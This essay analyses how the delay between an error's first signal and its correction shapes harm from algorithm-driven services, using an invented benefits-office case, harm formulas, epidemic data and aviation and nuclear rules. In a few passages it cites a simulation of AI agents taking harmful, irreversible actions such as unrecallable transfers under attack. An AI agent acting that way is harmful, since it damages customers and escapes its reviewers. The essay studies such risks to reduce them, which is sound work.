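# How the delay between discovering and correcting an error shapes the harm from AI-dependent systems

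## What happens between an error becoming visible and its correction?

An AI-dependent system is a service or institution that relies on an algorithm for its decisions or actions. The algorithm may be a set of fixed rules, as in software that calculates benefit payments, a statistical model built from past cases, or a general-purpose AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. Several of the best-documented failures involve only fixed rules, which are AI only in a loose sense. They belong with the failures of AI models because a single error in the algorithm reaches everyone whose case passes through it.

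A clerk who misreads a form harms one applicant and reads the next form afresh, but a program that makes the same mistake will repeat it on every similar form until someone changes the program. The harm from a repeating error therefore depends partly on how long it continues, and some of that time passes after evidence of the error has appeared in a letter, a log file or a test result. The *correction delay* is the time from the earliest such evidence to the correction of the fault. Estimating how much of the harm comes from this delay requires more precise terms than "discovered" and "fixed".

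### Six stages in an invented case

Suppose a benefits office handles 20,000 payments a week with a fixed-rule program, which compares claimants' earnings with a limit and cuts the payments of those who earn too much. An update makes the program treat some fortnightly wages as weekly wages, so a claimant who earned £400 in two weeks appears to have earned it in one. The program then wrongly cuts 200 payments a week. Nobody notices for 30 weeks, until a claimant complains. The office corrects the program ten weeks later.

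The *start of the error* is the day the update goes live, week 0. People in the office can only work out this date later, from their records.

The *first signal* is the earliest evidence available to someone that would show the error if read correctly. Here it is the complaint in week 30, because the claimant encloses a payslip that contradicts the program's figure. The 30 weeks before it are the *latent period*. Evidence can be a first signal even if nobody understands it. The clerk who opens the letter may well assume that the claimant has made a mistake.

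*Recognition* comes when the body that can fix the error accepts that the error exists. Suppose this happens in week 36, when the office's director reads an engineer's report and believes it. By then the office has had the evidence it needed for six weeks, and the program has kept running unchanged.

*Containment* means stopping or limiting further harm before anyone has fixed the fault. The director could suspend all automatic cuts that same afternoon, but the office would then temporarily overpay the claimants who really do earn too much. In the invented case she decides against a suspension, and the program makes another 800 wrong cuts before the correction arrives.

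*Correction* removes the fault or, if the problem is an old rule, replaces the rule. A *rollback* is a quick way to correct an error by returning the system to an earlier version believed to be sound. But suppose the faulty update also introduced new legal rates. A rollback would restore the outdated rates, so the engineers have to rewrite the wage calculation instead, and they finish in week 40. By then the program has wrongly cut 8,000 payments, 6,000 of them during the latent period and 2,000 during the correction delay.

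None of those claimants has got any money back yet. *Repair* means undoing wrong decisions already made or compensating people for them, and it has its own delay. The office must find the 8,000 payments, refund them, and decide what it owes to a family that fell behind on the rent. This could easily take longer than all the earlier steps combined.

The stages need not come in this order. A front-line worker who quietly overrides the cuts in her own cases contains the harm before her director has recognised the error. An office can start paying refunds while its engineers are still working on the fix.

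In real incidents, too, containment can happen without correction. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, studied several years of incidents at Microsoft, whose cloud hosts the GPT models. Among the severe incidents, bugs in the code caused 21.5%, but changes to the code resolved only 7.6%. Writing, testing and releasing new code takes time, and the engineers on call usually had a faster option. They improvised a remedy in 22.4% of cases, for instance by blocking a malicious user or throttling a customer whose requests were overloading the service, and they rolled back a change in 15.2%. Such remedies can restore service while the bug remains, so the "time to mitigate" that such companies record may end well before the bug is corrected.

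Security specialists make a similar distinction. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, lists containing an incident, eradicating it and recovering from it as separate tasks. When NIST published the previous edition in 2012, response and recovery usually took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, according to the guide. Most of the incidents it covers involve an attacker, unlike the benefits office case, but the separation of tasks applies to both.

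### Who knew, and when

"Discovery" is not one of the six stages because it does not happen on a single date. In the invented office, at least four people discover the error, and each discovers something slightly different.

| Who | What they know | Week | Time left until correction | Wrong cuts in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Her own payment is wrong | 30 | 10 weeks | 2,000 |
| Front-line worker | Several complaints look alike | 32 | 8 weeks | 1,600 |
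| Engineer | The program misreads fortnightly wages | 34 | 6 weeks | 1,200 |
| Director | The office has made an error and must fix it | 36 | 4 weeks | 800 |

The director can truthfully announce that her office corrected the error within four weeks of discovering it, even though the claimant, counting from the first signal, can truthfully say that it took ten. The main reason to count from the first signal is that, when the count starts at recognition, an office can spend longer disbelieving its claimants without its figure getting worse.

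Counting from the first signal is also vulnerable to hindsight. Suppose the number of cuts jumped in week 2, and a weekly table that nobody read recorded the jump. If the jump counts as the first signal, the latent period shrinks from 30 weeks to two and the correction delay grows from ten weeks to 38. The claimants' total loss is unchanged, but nearly all of it now falls under the correction delay. Whether the jump should count depends on whether it showed the error or only that something had changed. The people judging this already know about the error, so they will tend to find the old evidence clearer than it was.

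*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), an independent researcher's attempt to classify AI failures, draws a distinction that is partly useful here. It calls a failure structurally blind if no measurement of the signals available from the system could tell it apart from normal working, and incidentally blind if a known check would have caught it but nobody had installed the check. One of its examples of structural blindness comes from TRL, an open-source library for training language models, where a single-line mistake replaced a ratio that the program should have computed for each token (roughly, each piece of a word) with an average over the whole sequence. The training curves looked healthy throughout, and the mistake surfaced only when a contributor compared the code with the specification of another model. Bajaj is right that nothing measured during training would have revealed the mistake.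 But the comparison needed no new data, so on a strict reading of "available to someone" the first signal came as soon as that comparison was possible. No definition will remove every dispute of this kind, so a figure for correction delay is of little use without the date from which the delay is counted.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Commission's template for reporting serious AI incidents asks for a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but formally defines none of them. The end date could be the day someone fixed the system, the day the harm stopped, or the day someone made up for the harm. For the invented office, those dates could be a year apart. As a partial remedy, they mention having people filing reports mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

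Who notices an error first also affects how quickly it reaches someone who can fix it. Bajaj sorts failures into immediate ones, which trigger an alert within minutes, delayed ones, which take hours or days to find, and silent ones, which are found weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The wage error is silent in this sense. Sidhu and colleagues add that some harms are so thinly spread that companies depend entirely on reports from the people affected. Even at Microsoft, which has extensive monitoring, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Staff had to pass 14.3% of the reports from people on to a different team, compared with 9.3% of the monitors' alerts. This difference is modest, but it arises inside one company whose engineers all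 want the service to work. A complaint from a benefits claimant probably has to pass through more people before it reaches someone who can correct the error.

### Faulty algorithms and outdated rules

The program in the invented case is faulty because it does something its makers never intended. An *outdated rule* works as written but no longer fits the facts, the science or the law. The program would have an outdated rule if it read every wage correctly, but nobody updated its earnings limit after parliament raised the legal one. It would still wrongly cut 200 payments a week. An engineer who tested it against its specification would find nothing wrong, because the specification would itself be out of date.

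When a new law makes a program wrong, the error starts on the day the law takes effect, even though nothing in the program changed that day. The first signal is arguably the published law, so the latent period is close to zero and almost all of the error's duration counts as correction delay. The person who has to act may be a policy official with no access to the code.

With AI models, the two kinds of error can look the same to a user, who sees a wrong answer either way. Bajaj contrasts a model that returns old regulations because the documents it consults are out of date with a model whose answers changed after its supplier quietly updated it. Someone has to refresh the documents in the first case and deal with the supplier's new version in the second.

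AI models also complicate repetition, because a language model may give a bad answer to one user and a good answer to the next, whereas the benefits program makes the same mistake on the same input every time. The relevant measure is then the *hazard rate*, the chance of a harmful event per unit of time or use while the fault remains. In the benefits office, it is one in a hundred per payment. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. Here, the office's mistake counts as one error with one correction delay and 8,000 harmful effects.

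### What engineers measure

People who run online services have long timed their failures, and they commonly use two averages. *Mean time to detect* is the average time that incidents go unseen. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* (SRE stands for site reliability engineering) defines time to detect as the time from the start of the impact until an operator can see the incident. This covers the latent period and any further time before the first signal reaches someone who runs the system. In the invented case, that is 30 weeks if the complaints desk counts as an operator and 34 if only the engineers do. The O'Reilly engineers had the same problem and had to agree on start and end times before they could measure anything.

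*Mean time to repair* usually covers the rest, from detection until the service works again. Engineers at Google Cloud add the time to detect and the time to repair to get how long users are unhappy. Of the six stages, the time to repair includes recognition and then either containment or correction, whichever gets the service working. It leaves out repair in the sense of making good the harm. An engineer would count the benefits program as repaired in week 40, although no claimant has received any money by then.

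The abbreviation MTTR also causes confusion. Electropedia's *mean time to restoration* (2015), an entry in the international standard vocabulary for electrical engineering, gives MTTR as the abbreviation for that phrase and marks "mean time to repair" and "mean time to recovery" as deprecated. Restoration time starts at the failure (Electropedia's *time to restoration*, 2015), so it includes the time taken to detect the fault (Electropedia's *fault detection time*, 2024). Electropedia's *mean repair time* (2015) is a narrower average that excludes detection. The drilling industry's glossary, in IADC Lexicon's *Mean Time to Restoration*, divides restoration time into detecting the failure, waiting to begin the repair, repairing, and returning the part to service.

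For the benefits office, "time to repair" could mean 40 weeks from the start of the error, ten from the complaint, or the four that the engineers spent on the work. If nobody can determine when a failure began, the standard counts from detection. That rule is sensible for a pump, but it lets an institution with poor records report a shorter repair time. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, objects on statistical grounds to using such averages for decisions or trends, though the averages do at least name the intervals.

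### The claim and its rivals

Correction delay may be one of the main factors that determine how much harm errors cause in AI-dependent systems. In the benefits office, for example, each week of delay adds another 200 wrong cuts. Someone with the evidence could have prevented these cuts, but not the ones before week 30, when there was no evidence to act on.

But the invented numbers count against a simple version of the claim. Three quarters of the wrong cuts occurred in the latent period. Halving the correction delay would have prevented 1,000 wrong cuts, while halving the latent period would have prevented 3,000. On these figures, an office that could afford only one should probably choose better monitoring over a faster repair team, though other figures could favor the repair team.

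The harm depends on scale as well as delay. A program that wrongly cut 2,000 payments a week would do as much damage in one week as this one does in ten. Severity matters too, since losing £5 is an annoyance but losing the month's rent can leave someone homeless. Some harm is also harder to reverse. The office can refund a payment, but it may be unable to undo an eviction, however fast it corrects the program afterwards.

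Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a process can run for a long time under tight constraints and do little damage, while one brief action can have lasting consequences. They add that some harms may arrive before any response is possible. Their argument concerns extreme risk and is conceptual, without data, but this part of it also applies to lower-stakes systems. If all the harm comes at once, a faster correction can only prevent a repetition.

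Among these rival explanations, the latent period competes with correction delay, because every wrong cut falls either before the first signal or after it. Scale and severity multiply the effect of delay, since a week of delay does more harm when the system is larger or each error is worse. When harm is irreversible, speed is more valuable if further harm is still to come, because nobody can make that harm good later, but it is useless once a single event has done all the damage. A long delay followed by great harm is therefore weak evidence for the claim. A case supports it only if much of the harm came after the first signal and someone could have corrected or contained the error sooner.

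## How does harm grow with delay?

In the invented benefits office, the faulty program made 200 wrong cuts every week for 40 weeks, so each week of delay added the same amount of harm. Harm grows this evenly in few real systems. Weekly harm may rise as more people use the system, or fall as fewer people are left to be affected. The harm to each claimant may also grow as her debts build up while she waits for a refund. How much a slow correction matters depends largely on which of these is happening.

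### A model of the harm

Take the number of people or operations exposed in a given week, multiply it by the error rate and by the damage that each error does, and add up the results for every week that the error lasts. Then subtract whatever someone later makes good:

*H* = Σ (*Nₜ* × *pₜ* × *dₜ*) − *R*, for weeks *t* = 1, 2, …, *L* + *D*

| Symbol | Meaning | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
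| *H* | Total harm that remains | 8,000 wrong cuts so far |
| *t* | Week, counted from the start of the error | 1 to 40 |
| *Nₜ* | People or operations exposed in week *t* | 20,000 payments |
| *pₜ* | Error rate, the share of them that goes wrong | 0.01 |
| *dₜ* | Damage per error | One wrong cut |
| *L* | Latent period | 30 weeks |
| *D* | Correction delay | 10 weeks |
| *R* | Harm that repair later undoes | None yet |

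The sum matches the earlier count of 8,000 wrong cuts, 6,000 of them before the first signal. If the office refunded 5,000 of the 8,000 so promptly that the claimants lost nothing else, *R* would be 5,000 and *H* would fall to 3,000. A refund that arrives after an eviction reduces *H* by much less.

The factors used to estimate harm are standard. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates exposure from harm per unit of exposure, because a rising count of incidents may mean that a system has become more dangerous or only that more people use it. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), an untested proposal for evaluating AI systems, multiplies the probability of a failure by the probability that it leads to harm and by the expected severity. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts a formula that banks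 use for bad loans. Its three factors are the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", meaning the number of accounts, records or dollars that the action can reach.

The factors have to be multiplied week by week, because multiplying their averages understates the harm if they tend to rise in the same weeks. In a simulation of AI agents that deal with customers, Nagaraj and Lee let an occasional attack make harmful actions more likely, harder to reverse and wider in reach, all at once. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per customer session, but the true figure was $1,775. Their parameters are illustrative, so the size of the gap means little, but using averages should understate the harm wherever the factors rise together.

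### Steady, growing and saturating harm

Suppose that other offices keep adopting the benefits program, and the number of payments grows by 10% a week from the original 20,000. The program then makes about 32,900 wrong cuts by week 30 and 88,500 by week 40, so the last ten weeks cause about 63% of the harm. At this rate of growth, the last ten weeks account for more than 61% of the total however long the latent period is. No benefits system could grow like this for long, because by week 40 it would handle over 800,000 payments a week, but a newly released AI product might do so for a while.

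Suppose instead that the fault can harm only the 2,000 claimants whose employers pay them fortnightly, and that it harms each of them once, by closing the claim. Each week the program closes a tenth of these claimants' open claims. It closes 200 in the first week, as before, but the weekly number falls as fewer claims remain open. By week 30 it has closed about 1,915, and the next ten weeks add only 55. An office that learned of the error in week 30 would spare very few claimants by correcting it quickly, although the 1,915 already harmed would still benefit from a quick repair of the harm.

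One formula covers all three cases. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews statistical methods for spotting a change in a stream of data and describes a penalty for late detection, credited to Poor. After *n* weeks the penalty is (βⁿ − 1)/(β − 1), where β is the ratio of the penalty added each week to that added the week before. Each week adds more than the last if β is above 1 and less if it is below 1, and as β approaches 1 the penalty approaches a straight line. Multiplied by 200, the formula gives exactly the harm in the growing office when β is 1.1 and in the saturating office when β is 0.9. Poor's formula concerns the delay until detection, but the arithmetic is the same for a delay until correction.

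Software engineers also use the saturating curve to model how many distinct faults testers have found by time *t*. The Goel–Okumoto model, which *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (2024) sets out, puts this number at *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)), where *a* is the number they would find if they tested forever and *b* is the rate of finding them. For the closed claims, *a* would be 2,000 and *b* about 0.105 per week.

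The best evidence on growing harm comes from epidemics. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of the first wave of Covid-19 in Spain, gives the rule that, under steady exponential growth, delaying the whole response by one doubling time doubles infections, hospital admissions and deaths. For England, *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* puts deaths in the first wave at 48,600 and estimates that locking down one week earlier would have reduced them to 25,600, while locking down one week later would have raised them to 132,800. The uncertainty is wide, with a range of 15,900 to 38,400 for the earlier lockdown. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, a separate simulation, estimates that confirmed cases would have fallen by 74% if measures had come one week earlier and by 93%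 if they had come two weeks earlier, so each week divides the total by almost four.

In some outbreaks, deaths rise less steeply with delay. *How mathematical modelling can inform outbreak response vaccination* cites a model of the 2015–16 yellow fever outbreak in Angola, in which a 60-day delay in vaccination more than doubled deaths and a 180-day delay raised them fivefold. Under steady exponential growth, a doubling after 60 days would have become an eightfold rise after 180, so the increase in deaths here was closer to proportional to the delay.

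The comparison with AI-dependent systems is also limited because a wrong cut to one claimant's benefits does not cause a wrong cut to her neighbor's. The epidemic curve fits an algorithmic error only if use of the system is growing or other systems take in its faulty output and pass it on.

### Damage that mounts for each person

So far, each error has done the same damage however long it went uncorrected. Now suppose that every wrong cut costs a different claimant £50 and puts her behind on the rent, and that her landlord charges £5 for each week she stays in arrears. By week 40, the program has withheld £400,000, but the landlords have charged £820,000.

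Of those charges, £355,000 built up after the first signal. Of that, £300,000 fell on the 6,000 claimants whose payments the program had already cut by week 30, and £55,000 fell on the 2,000 whose payments it cut afterwards. If the office had corrected the program on the day of the complaint but refunded nobody, it would have prevented the £55,000 in charges and the £100,000 that the program withheld between weeks 30 and 40, but not the £300,000. After week 40, the charges continue at £40,000 a week until the refunds arrive. When damage builds up in this way, a slow repair can do more harm than a slow correction, and an office that reports only its correction delay will miss most of the problem.

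Some harm increases in sudden steps as the delay grows. If landlords evict after eight weeks of arrears, a refund must arrive within those eight weeks to save a claimant's home.

### A single catastrophe

For some faults the main worry is one disastrous event that may or may not happen while the fault remains. If the hazard rate λ is constant, the probability that the event has happened by time *t* is

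*P* = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

With a hazard rate of 0.01 per week, the probability of a disaster is about 26% by week 30 and 33% by week 40. Someone who learns of the fault in week 30, with no disaster so far, can ignore the 26%, because that danger has passed. She can still affect the risk over the next ten weeks, which is about 9.5%. Aviation regulators reason similarly when they limit how long an aircraft may fly with a known fault.

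Nagaraj and Lee use a version of this formula that counts steps instead of weeks. If an AI agent has a chance *h* of doing something harmful at each step, and takes *T* steps before anyone reviews its work, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. Doubling *T* less than doubles this chance, though they mistakenly write that it more than doubles it when *h* is small. With *h* at 1%, ten steps give 9.6% and twenty give 18.2%. The chance grows almost in proportion to *T* while it is small, then more slowly, because the first harmful action is increasingly likely to have happened already. At a hazard rate of 0.2 per week, the disaster would almost certainly have happened before the complaint, and by then the correction delay would make no difference to it.

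They also argue that only prevention works against irreversible harm. In their model, recoverability is the chance of detecting a harmful action in time, multiplied by the chance of remedying it once detected. If a money transfer cannot be recalled, the chance of a remedy is zero, so better detection does not help. This assumes that reviewers cannot stop the transfer before it goes out. In one of their simulations, reviewers can block such actions, and their reviews reduce the risk.

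Correcting a known fault before it causes a disaster is also prevention. Maintenance engineers have built a class of models around the *delay time*, the interval between the appearance of a hidden defect and the failure it causes. *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019) credits Christer with proposing the idea in 1982. In these models, a long delay time helps because it gives inspectors more chances to find the defect before anything breaks.

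### When discovery changes the rate

Weekly harm can rise or fall once people know of the error, but none of the curves above account for this.

If the front-line workers had started checking cuts by hand in week 30 and caught half of the wrong ones, the remaining ten weeks would have produced 1,000 wrong cuts instead of 2,000. The suspension the director decided against in week 36 would have prevented every wrong cut in the last four weeks. With the suspension in place, a faster correction could only have shortened the period of overpayments. After full containment, the benefit of a faster correction therefore depends on how much harm the containment itself causes. That harm can be great if the system is a hospital's only means of sorting urgent cases.

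*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses the term *correctability* for this difference. It rates a system's correctability as high if operators can switch it off without disrupting anything or quickly hand over to a backup, and as low if there is no alternative and the service has to keep running.

The rate of harm can also rise. Suppose the fault made the program overpay anyone who entered wages in a certain format. The loss would be small while only one claimant knew this, but it could multiply within days if she posted it online. Security flaws carry the same danger when they become public before a fix exists. A hasty fix can also raise the rate, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

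### Earlier detection or faster correction?

The previous section compared halving the latent period with halving the correction delay for the steady office. The same comparison is possible for all five kinds of harm, with the same periods of 30 and ten weeks and the assumption that discovery does not change the rate. The figures for the landlords' charges also assume that refunds arrive on the day of the correction.

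| Kind of harm | Total by week 40 | Share after the first signal | Saved by halving the latent period | Saved by halving the correction delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 8,000 cuts | 25% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Growing 10% a week | 88,500 cuts | 63% | 68,800 | 34,300 |
| Saturating | 1,970 closed claims | 3% | 114 | about 20 |
| Mounting per person | £820,000 in charges | 43% | £495,000 | £190,000 |
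| Single catastrophe | 33% probability | 21% | 10.8 points | 3.4 points |

Halving the latent period prevents more harm than halving the correction delay in every row, including the growing office, where most of the harm comes after the first signal. If the complaint arrives a week earlier and the office then takes its usual ten weeks, the correction also comes a week earlier. Shortening either interval by a week removes the same week of error, which is the last and most harmful one. When harm depends only on how long the error lasts, halving the latent period therefore prevents more harm because it is the longer interval. The share of harm that falls within the correction delay is a poor guide to whether to spend money on detection or correction.

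A correction team can still be the better investment if the correction delay is longer than the latent period or cheaper to shorten. With an outdated rule, for example, the latent period may be close to zero, so most of the delay comes from correction. A manager who can read a complaint on the day it arrives saves weeks at almost no cost, while a monitoring system that would have found the wage error by itself might take a year to build.

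The remaining reason is a change in the rate at discovery. Call the weekly harm *r*₁ before the first signal and *r*₂ after it, and suppose that each is constant. Leaving repair aside, the total is

*H* = *r*₁*L* + *r*₂*D*

Shortening the latent period *L* by a week prevents *r*₁ of harm, and shortening the correction delay *D* by a week prevents *r*₂. A week's faster correction is therefore worth more than a week's earlier detection if discovery increases the weekly harm, and less if people contain part of it. If both intervals could be cut by the same percentage, faster correction would prevent more harm only when *r*₂*D* is greater than *r*₁*L*. In the benefits office, the latent period is three times as long as the correction delay, so the weekly harm would have to more than triple after the first signal. The half-effective checks by hand instead lower it from 200 to 100, which strengthens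 the case for earlier detection. An online trick that multiplied the losses by ten would favor faster correction.

The closest published counterpart to this comparison comes from public health. For six diseases in the Netherlands, Bonačić Marinović, Swaan and colleagues (2015) estimated what share of the infections a patient would cause had already happened by the time the authorities heard of the case. In *Quantifying Reporting Timeliness to Improve Outbreak Control*, they argued that this share, rather than a count of days, should be used to judge how quickly doctors and laboratories report a disease. The first signal here is the onset of symptoms.

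| Disease | Median reporting delay | Infections already caused at first symptoms | Infections already caused at report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis A | 8.6 days | 48% | 82% |
| Hepatitis B | 14.7 days | 81% | 91% |
| Shigellosis | 14.6 days | 23% | 96% |

Hepatitis B and shigellosis (a bacterial infection of the gut) have almost the same reporting delay, about two weeks. But the delay accounts for about 10% of the infections that a hepatitis B patient causes and 73% of those that a shigellosis patient causes, because shigellosis spreads faster and more of its transmission happens before the report arrives. These figures are also optimistic about the authorities' response, since Bonačić Marinović and colleagues assume that all transmission stops as soon as the report arrives.

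The Dutch authorities would gain little from faster shigellosis reporting unless it were much faster. A shigellosis patient typically infects others within days, so by day 14 there is almost nothing left to prevent, and a report on day 13 would prevent little more. When the researchers also counted infections caused by people the first patient had infected, reporting one day sooner cut the number of those infections that occurred before the report by 2.4% for shigellosis and 9.7% for hepatitis A. The value of a slightly faster correction depends on how much harm is still occurring at the end of the delay, not on the total harm over the whole delay, which shows only what an instant correction would have been worth.

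Sometimes even an instant correction would be too late. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* derives the threshold for an outbreak in which each patient would infect *R*₀ others. If more than 1/*R*₀ of transmission comes from people with few symptoms, perfect and immediate isolation of everyone with clear symptoms will not control the outbreak. With an *R*₀ of 3, the threshold is one third. An office can apply a similar test. If it can tolerate at most 5,000 wrong cuts, the program passed that limit in week 25, five weeks before anyone complained, so no correction after the first complaint, however fast, could have kept the total below it.

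Reliability engineers combine the time taken to discover a fault and the time taken to repair it in a single formula. For safety equipment in industrial plants, Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* calculates the average share of time a device is out of action by multiplying its failure rate by its mean downtime. If a fault stays hidden until the next routine test, the mean downtime is half the interval between tests plus the repair time. With a yearly test and a one-week repair, that is 27 weeks. Testing twice as often would shorten it by 13 weeks, while repairing twice as fast would shorten it by half a week. The *Partial Proof Testing Example* from HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, leaves out repair time on the assumption that it is small compared with the test interval.

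That assumption is reasonable for a valve with a spare in the storeroom, but it would not be for a public body that takes years to change a rule. The engineers' formula also assumes that the test finds the fault. The benefits office ran no tests, but an audit every eight weeks that reliably caught such errors would have shortened the average latent period to four weeks and prevented about 5,200 of the 8,000 wrong cuts.

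A more sensitive alarm detects errors earlier but also goes off more often when nothing is wrong. According to Halme and Koivunen, when false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable detection delay is roughly log(γ)/*I*, where γ is the average number of observations between false alarms and *I* measures how different the data look after the change. For bell-curve data whose average shifts by half a standard deviation, *I* is 0.125, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 18 observations to the delay. That is less than three weeks with daily observations and more than four months with weekly ones. A shift half as large takes four times as long to detect at the same rate of false alarms. Subtle errors therefore tend to have long latent periods even with good monitoring.

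The model also treats *D* as fixed, which is often wrong, because accumulating harm can slow down the people who have to deal with it. *Causes of delayed outbreak responses and their impacts on epidemic spread* (Tao, Probert and colleagues, 2021) examined the 2001 British foot-and-mouth epidemic, in which the authorities slaughtered animals on infected farms. Over the whole epidemic, every ten additional farms waiting for slaughter was associated with a 13% fall in the daily rate at which teams completed it. Models that assumed prompt, fixed response times grossly underestimated the epidemic's severity. Before April, however, the response had been faster when more farms were waiting. Tao and colleagues suggest that the early delays came from low awareness while reports were scarce, and the later ones from a shortage of capacity. A benefits office could go through the same two phases, with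 staff dismissing the first few complaints as claimants' mistakes and later struggling to process several thousand.

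## How do aviation and nuclear power limit the time a known fault may remain?

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set limits in advance on how long a known fault may remain. They decide how much risk a single fault may add, estimate the fault's hazard rate, and calculate how long it would take to add that much risk. The hypothetical benefits office had no such limit, so correcting its program took as long as the staff needed.

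In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must issue an *airworthiness directive* when a deficiency makes an aircraft unsafe and probably affects other aircraft too. The directive is an order that states the unsafe condition, the aircraft concerned, the action required and the time allowed for it. EASA's guidance includes a method for judging how long that time can be.

### A budget of risk

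The method starts from a target for large passenger aircraft. Faults in the aircraft itself, as opposed to the way people operate it, should cause no more than one catastrophe in 10 million flying hours. Over a design life of 60,000 hours, an aircraft that only just met the target would have a 6 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe. EASA assigns three quarters of that to the basic risk of the design and keeps a quarter for defects that come to light in service. It reckons that ten such defects might turn up during an aircraft's life, so each of them gets a tenth of the quarter:

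60,000 × (1 / 10,000,000) × (1/4) × (1/10) = 0.00015

One defect may therefore add 1.5 in 10,000 to the chance of losing the aircraft. When probabilities are this small, the chance of a disaster by time *t* is almost exactly the hazard rate multiplied by *t*, so the permitted time in flying hours is

*T* = 0.00015 / λ

where λ is the hazard rate per flying hour. EASA's reaction table follows from this division.

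| Chance of catastrophe from the defect, per flying hour | Average time allowed, in flying hours | On the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 million | 3,750 | 15 months |
| 1 in 20 million | 3,000 | 12 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 | 6 months |
| 1 in 5 million | 750 | 3 months |
| 1 in 2 million | 300 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | 150 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15 | Return to base |

The calendar column assumes that an aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, and its shorter entries are rounded up.

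The size of the budget is a judgement. EASA argues that an aircraft that spent a tenth of its life at ten times the normal risk would have an average lifetime risk about double the normal level, and that the public might not accept this. An increase of a third over the design risk seemed more suitable, and that increase would make up a quarter of the new total. A regulator that preferred an increase of a sixth would have a budget about half the size, and every time limit in the table would shrink accordingly.

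The times are also averages across the affected aircraft. If airlines correct a fleet at an even pace and the average aircraft waits 1,500 hours, the last one waits about 3,000. The risk must be calculated only over aircraft that may have the defect. An airline that knows which ten of its hundred aircraft are defective cannot divide the hazard rate by ten by counting the ninety sound ones. It may average the risk over all hundred if it knows that some have the defect but not which.

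The risk allowance covers only the period of corrective action, not the latent period before discovery, so a defect that has been present for years gets the same permitted time as one that appeared last week. This is reasonable for deciding what to do next, but an aircraft whose defects go undiscovered for long periods may exceed its target for lifetime risk even if its operator meets every deadline.

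The division also assumes a constant hazard rate. If a crack grows with every flight, the hazard rate rises, and a permitted time calculated from today's rate will be too long.

### Grounding and large fleets

Taken literally, the formula would allow an aircraft to fly for nine minutes with a fault that had a 1 in 1,000 chance per hour of destroying it. The effect on the aircraft's lifetime risk would be acceptable, but the passengers on that flight would be in great danger. EASA therefore stops using the table at a rate of 2 in a million per hour, 20 times the target. At that rate, the defect is twice as dangerous as all other causes of fatal accidents combined, including pilot error and bad weather. Above that rate, the only option is to ground the aircraft, perhaps with special permission to fly it home empty.

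Large fleets need a further limit. If each of 100 aircraft uses its full risk allowance of 0.00015, the chance that one of them crashes before the correction is 1.5%. With 2,000 aircraft it would be about 26%, even though the risk to each passenger is the same. EASA therefore caps the chance of a catastrophe across the whole affected fleet at 10%. This cap becomes the stricter limit above about 670 aircraft, and for a fleet of 2,000 it cuts the permitted time to a third. A defect with a rate of 1 in 10 million per hour would then have to be corrected within an average of 500 hours instead of 1,500.

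The order of the steps matters as much as the limits. Before consulting the table, engineers look for anything that would reduce the danger immediately, such as extra inspections, new crew drills or route restrictions. They then identify the aircraft that are still exposed, estimate the remaining hazard rate with reasonably cautious assumptions, and only then look up the time. Suppose a defect has a rate of 5 in a million, which is above the grounding limit. If an inspection before each flight would catch nine cases in ten, the remaining rate is 1 in 2 million and the aircraft may fly for another 300 hours. In the terms used for the benefits office, containment allows more time for correction, but that time is safe only if engineers have not overestimated how well the containment works.

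EASA describes the resulting time as a theoretical maximum and says that nobody should use it to delay a correction that could be made sooner without great expense or disruption. It accepts that grounding aircraft deprives the public of a service, and that regulators have often weighed the cost of a correction against the cost of a crash multiplied by its probability. But it allows that comparison only among options that stay within the risk target, so a high cost does not make correction optional.

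A manufacturer must also report the fault to the regulator within 72 hours of identifying a possible unsafe condition. Within 30 days it should explain what it has done to contain the danger and, if the condition is unsafe, why the aircraft can keep flying until the fault is corrected. EASA encourages companies to finish their analysis within three months, but it warns that rushing to meet this deadline without finding the root cause could make flying less safe. These deadlines do little about a manufacturer that is slow to take the evidence seriously, because the 72 hours start only when the manufacturer recognizes the possible danger.

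### Completion times in nuclear plants

American nuclear regulation limits the latent period and the correction delay separately. Each plant's licence includes technical specifications, which state how often staff must test safety equipment and how long the reactor may keep running when a piece of it is out of service. If staff have not restored the equipment within this second limit, called the *completion time*, they may have to shut the reactor down.

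More frequent tests find hidden failures sooner, but they can also do harm. A test can take a pump out of service temporarily, wear out its parts or disturb the rest of the plant, and a technician may forget to reopen a valve afterwards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.177, therefore recommends a test frequency at which the benefit at least equals the harm.

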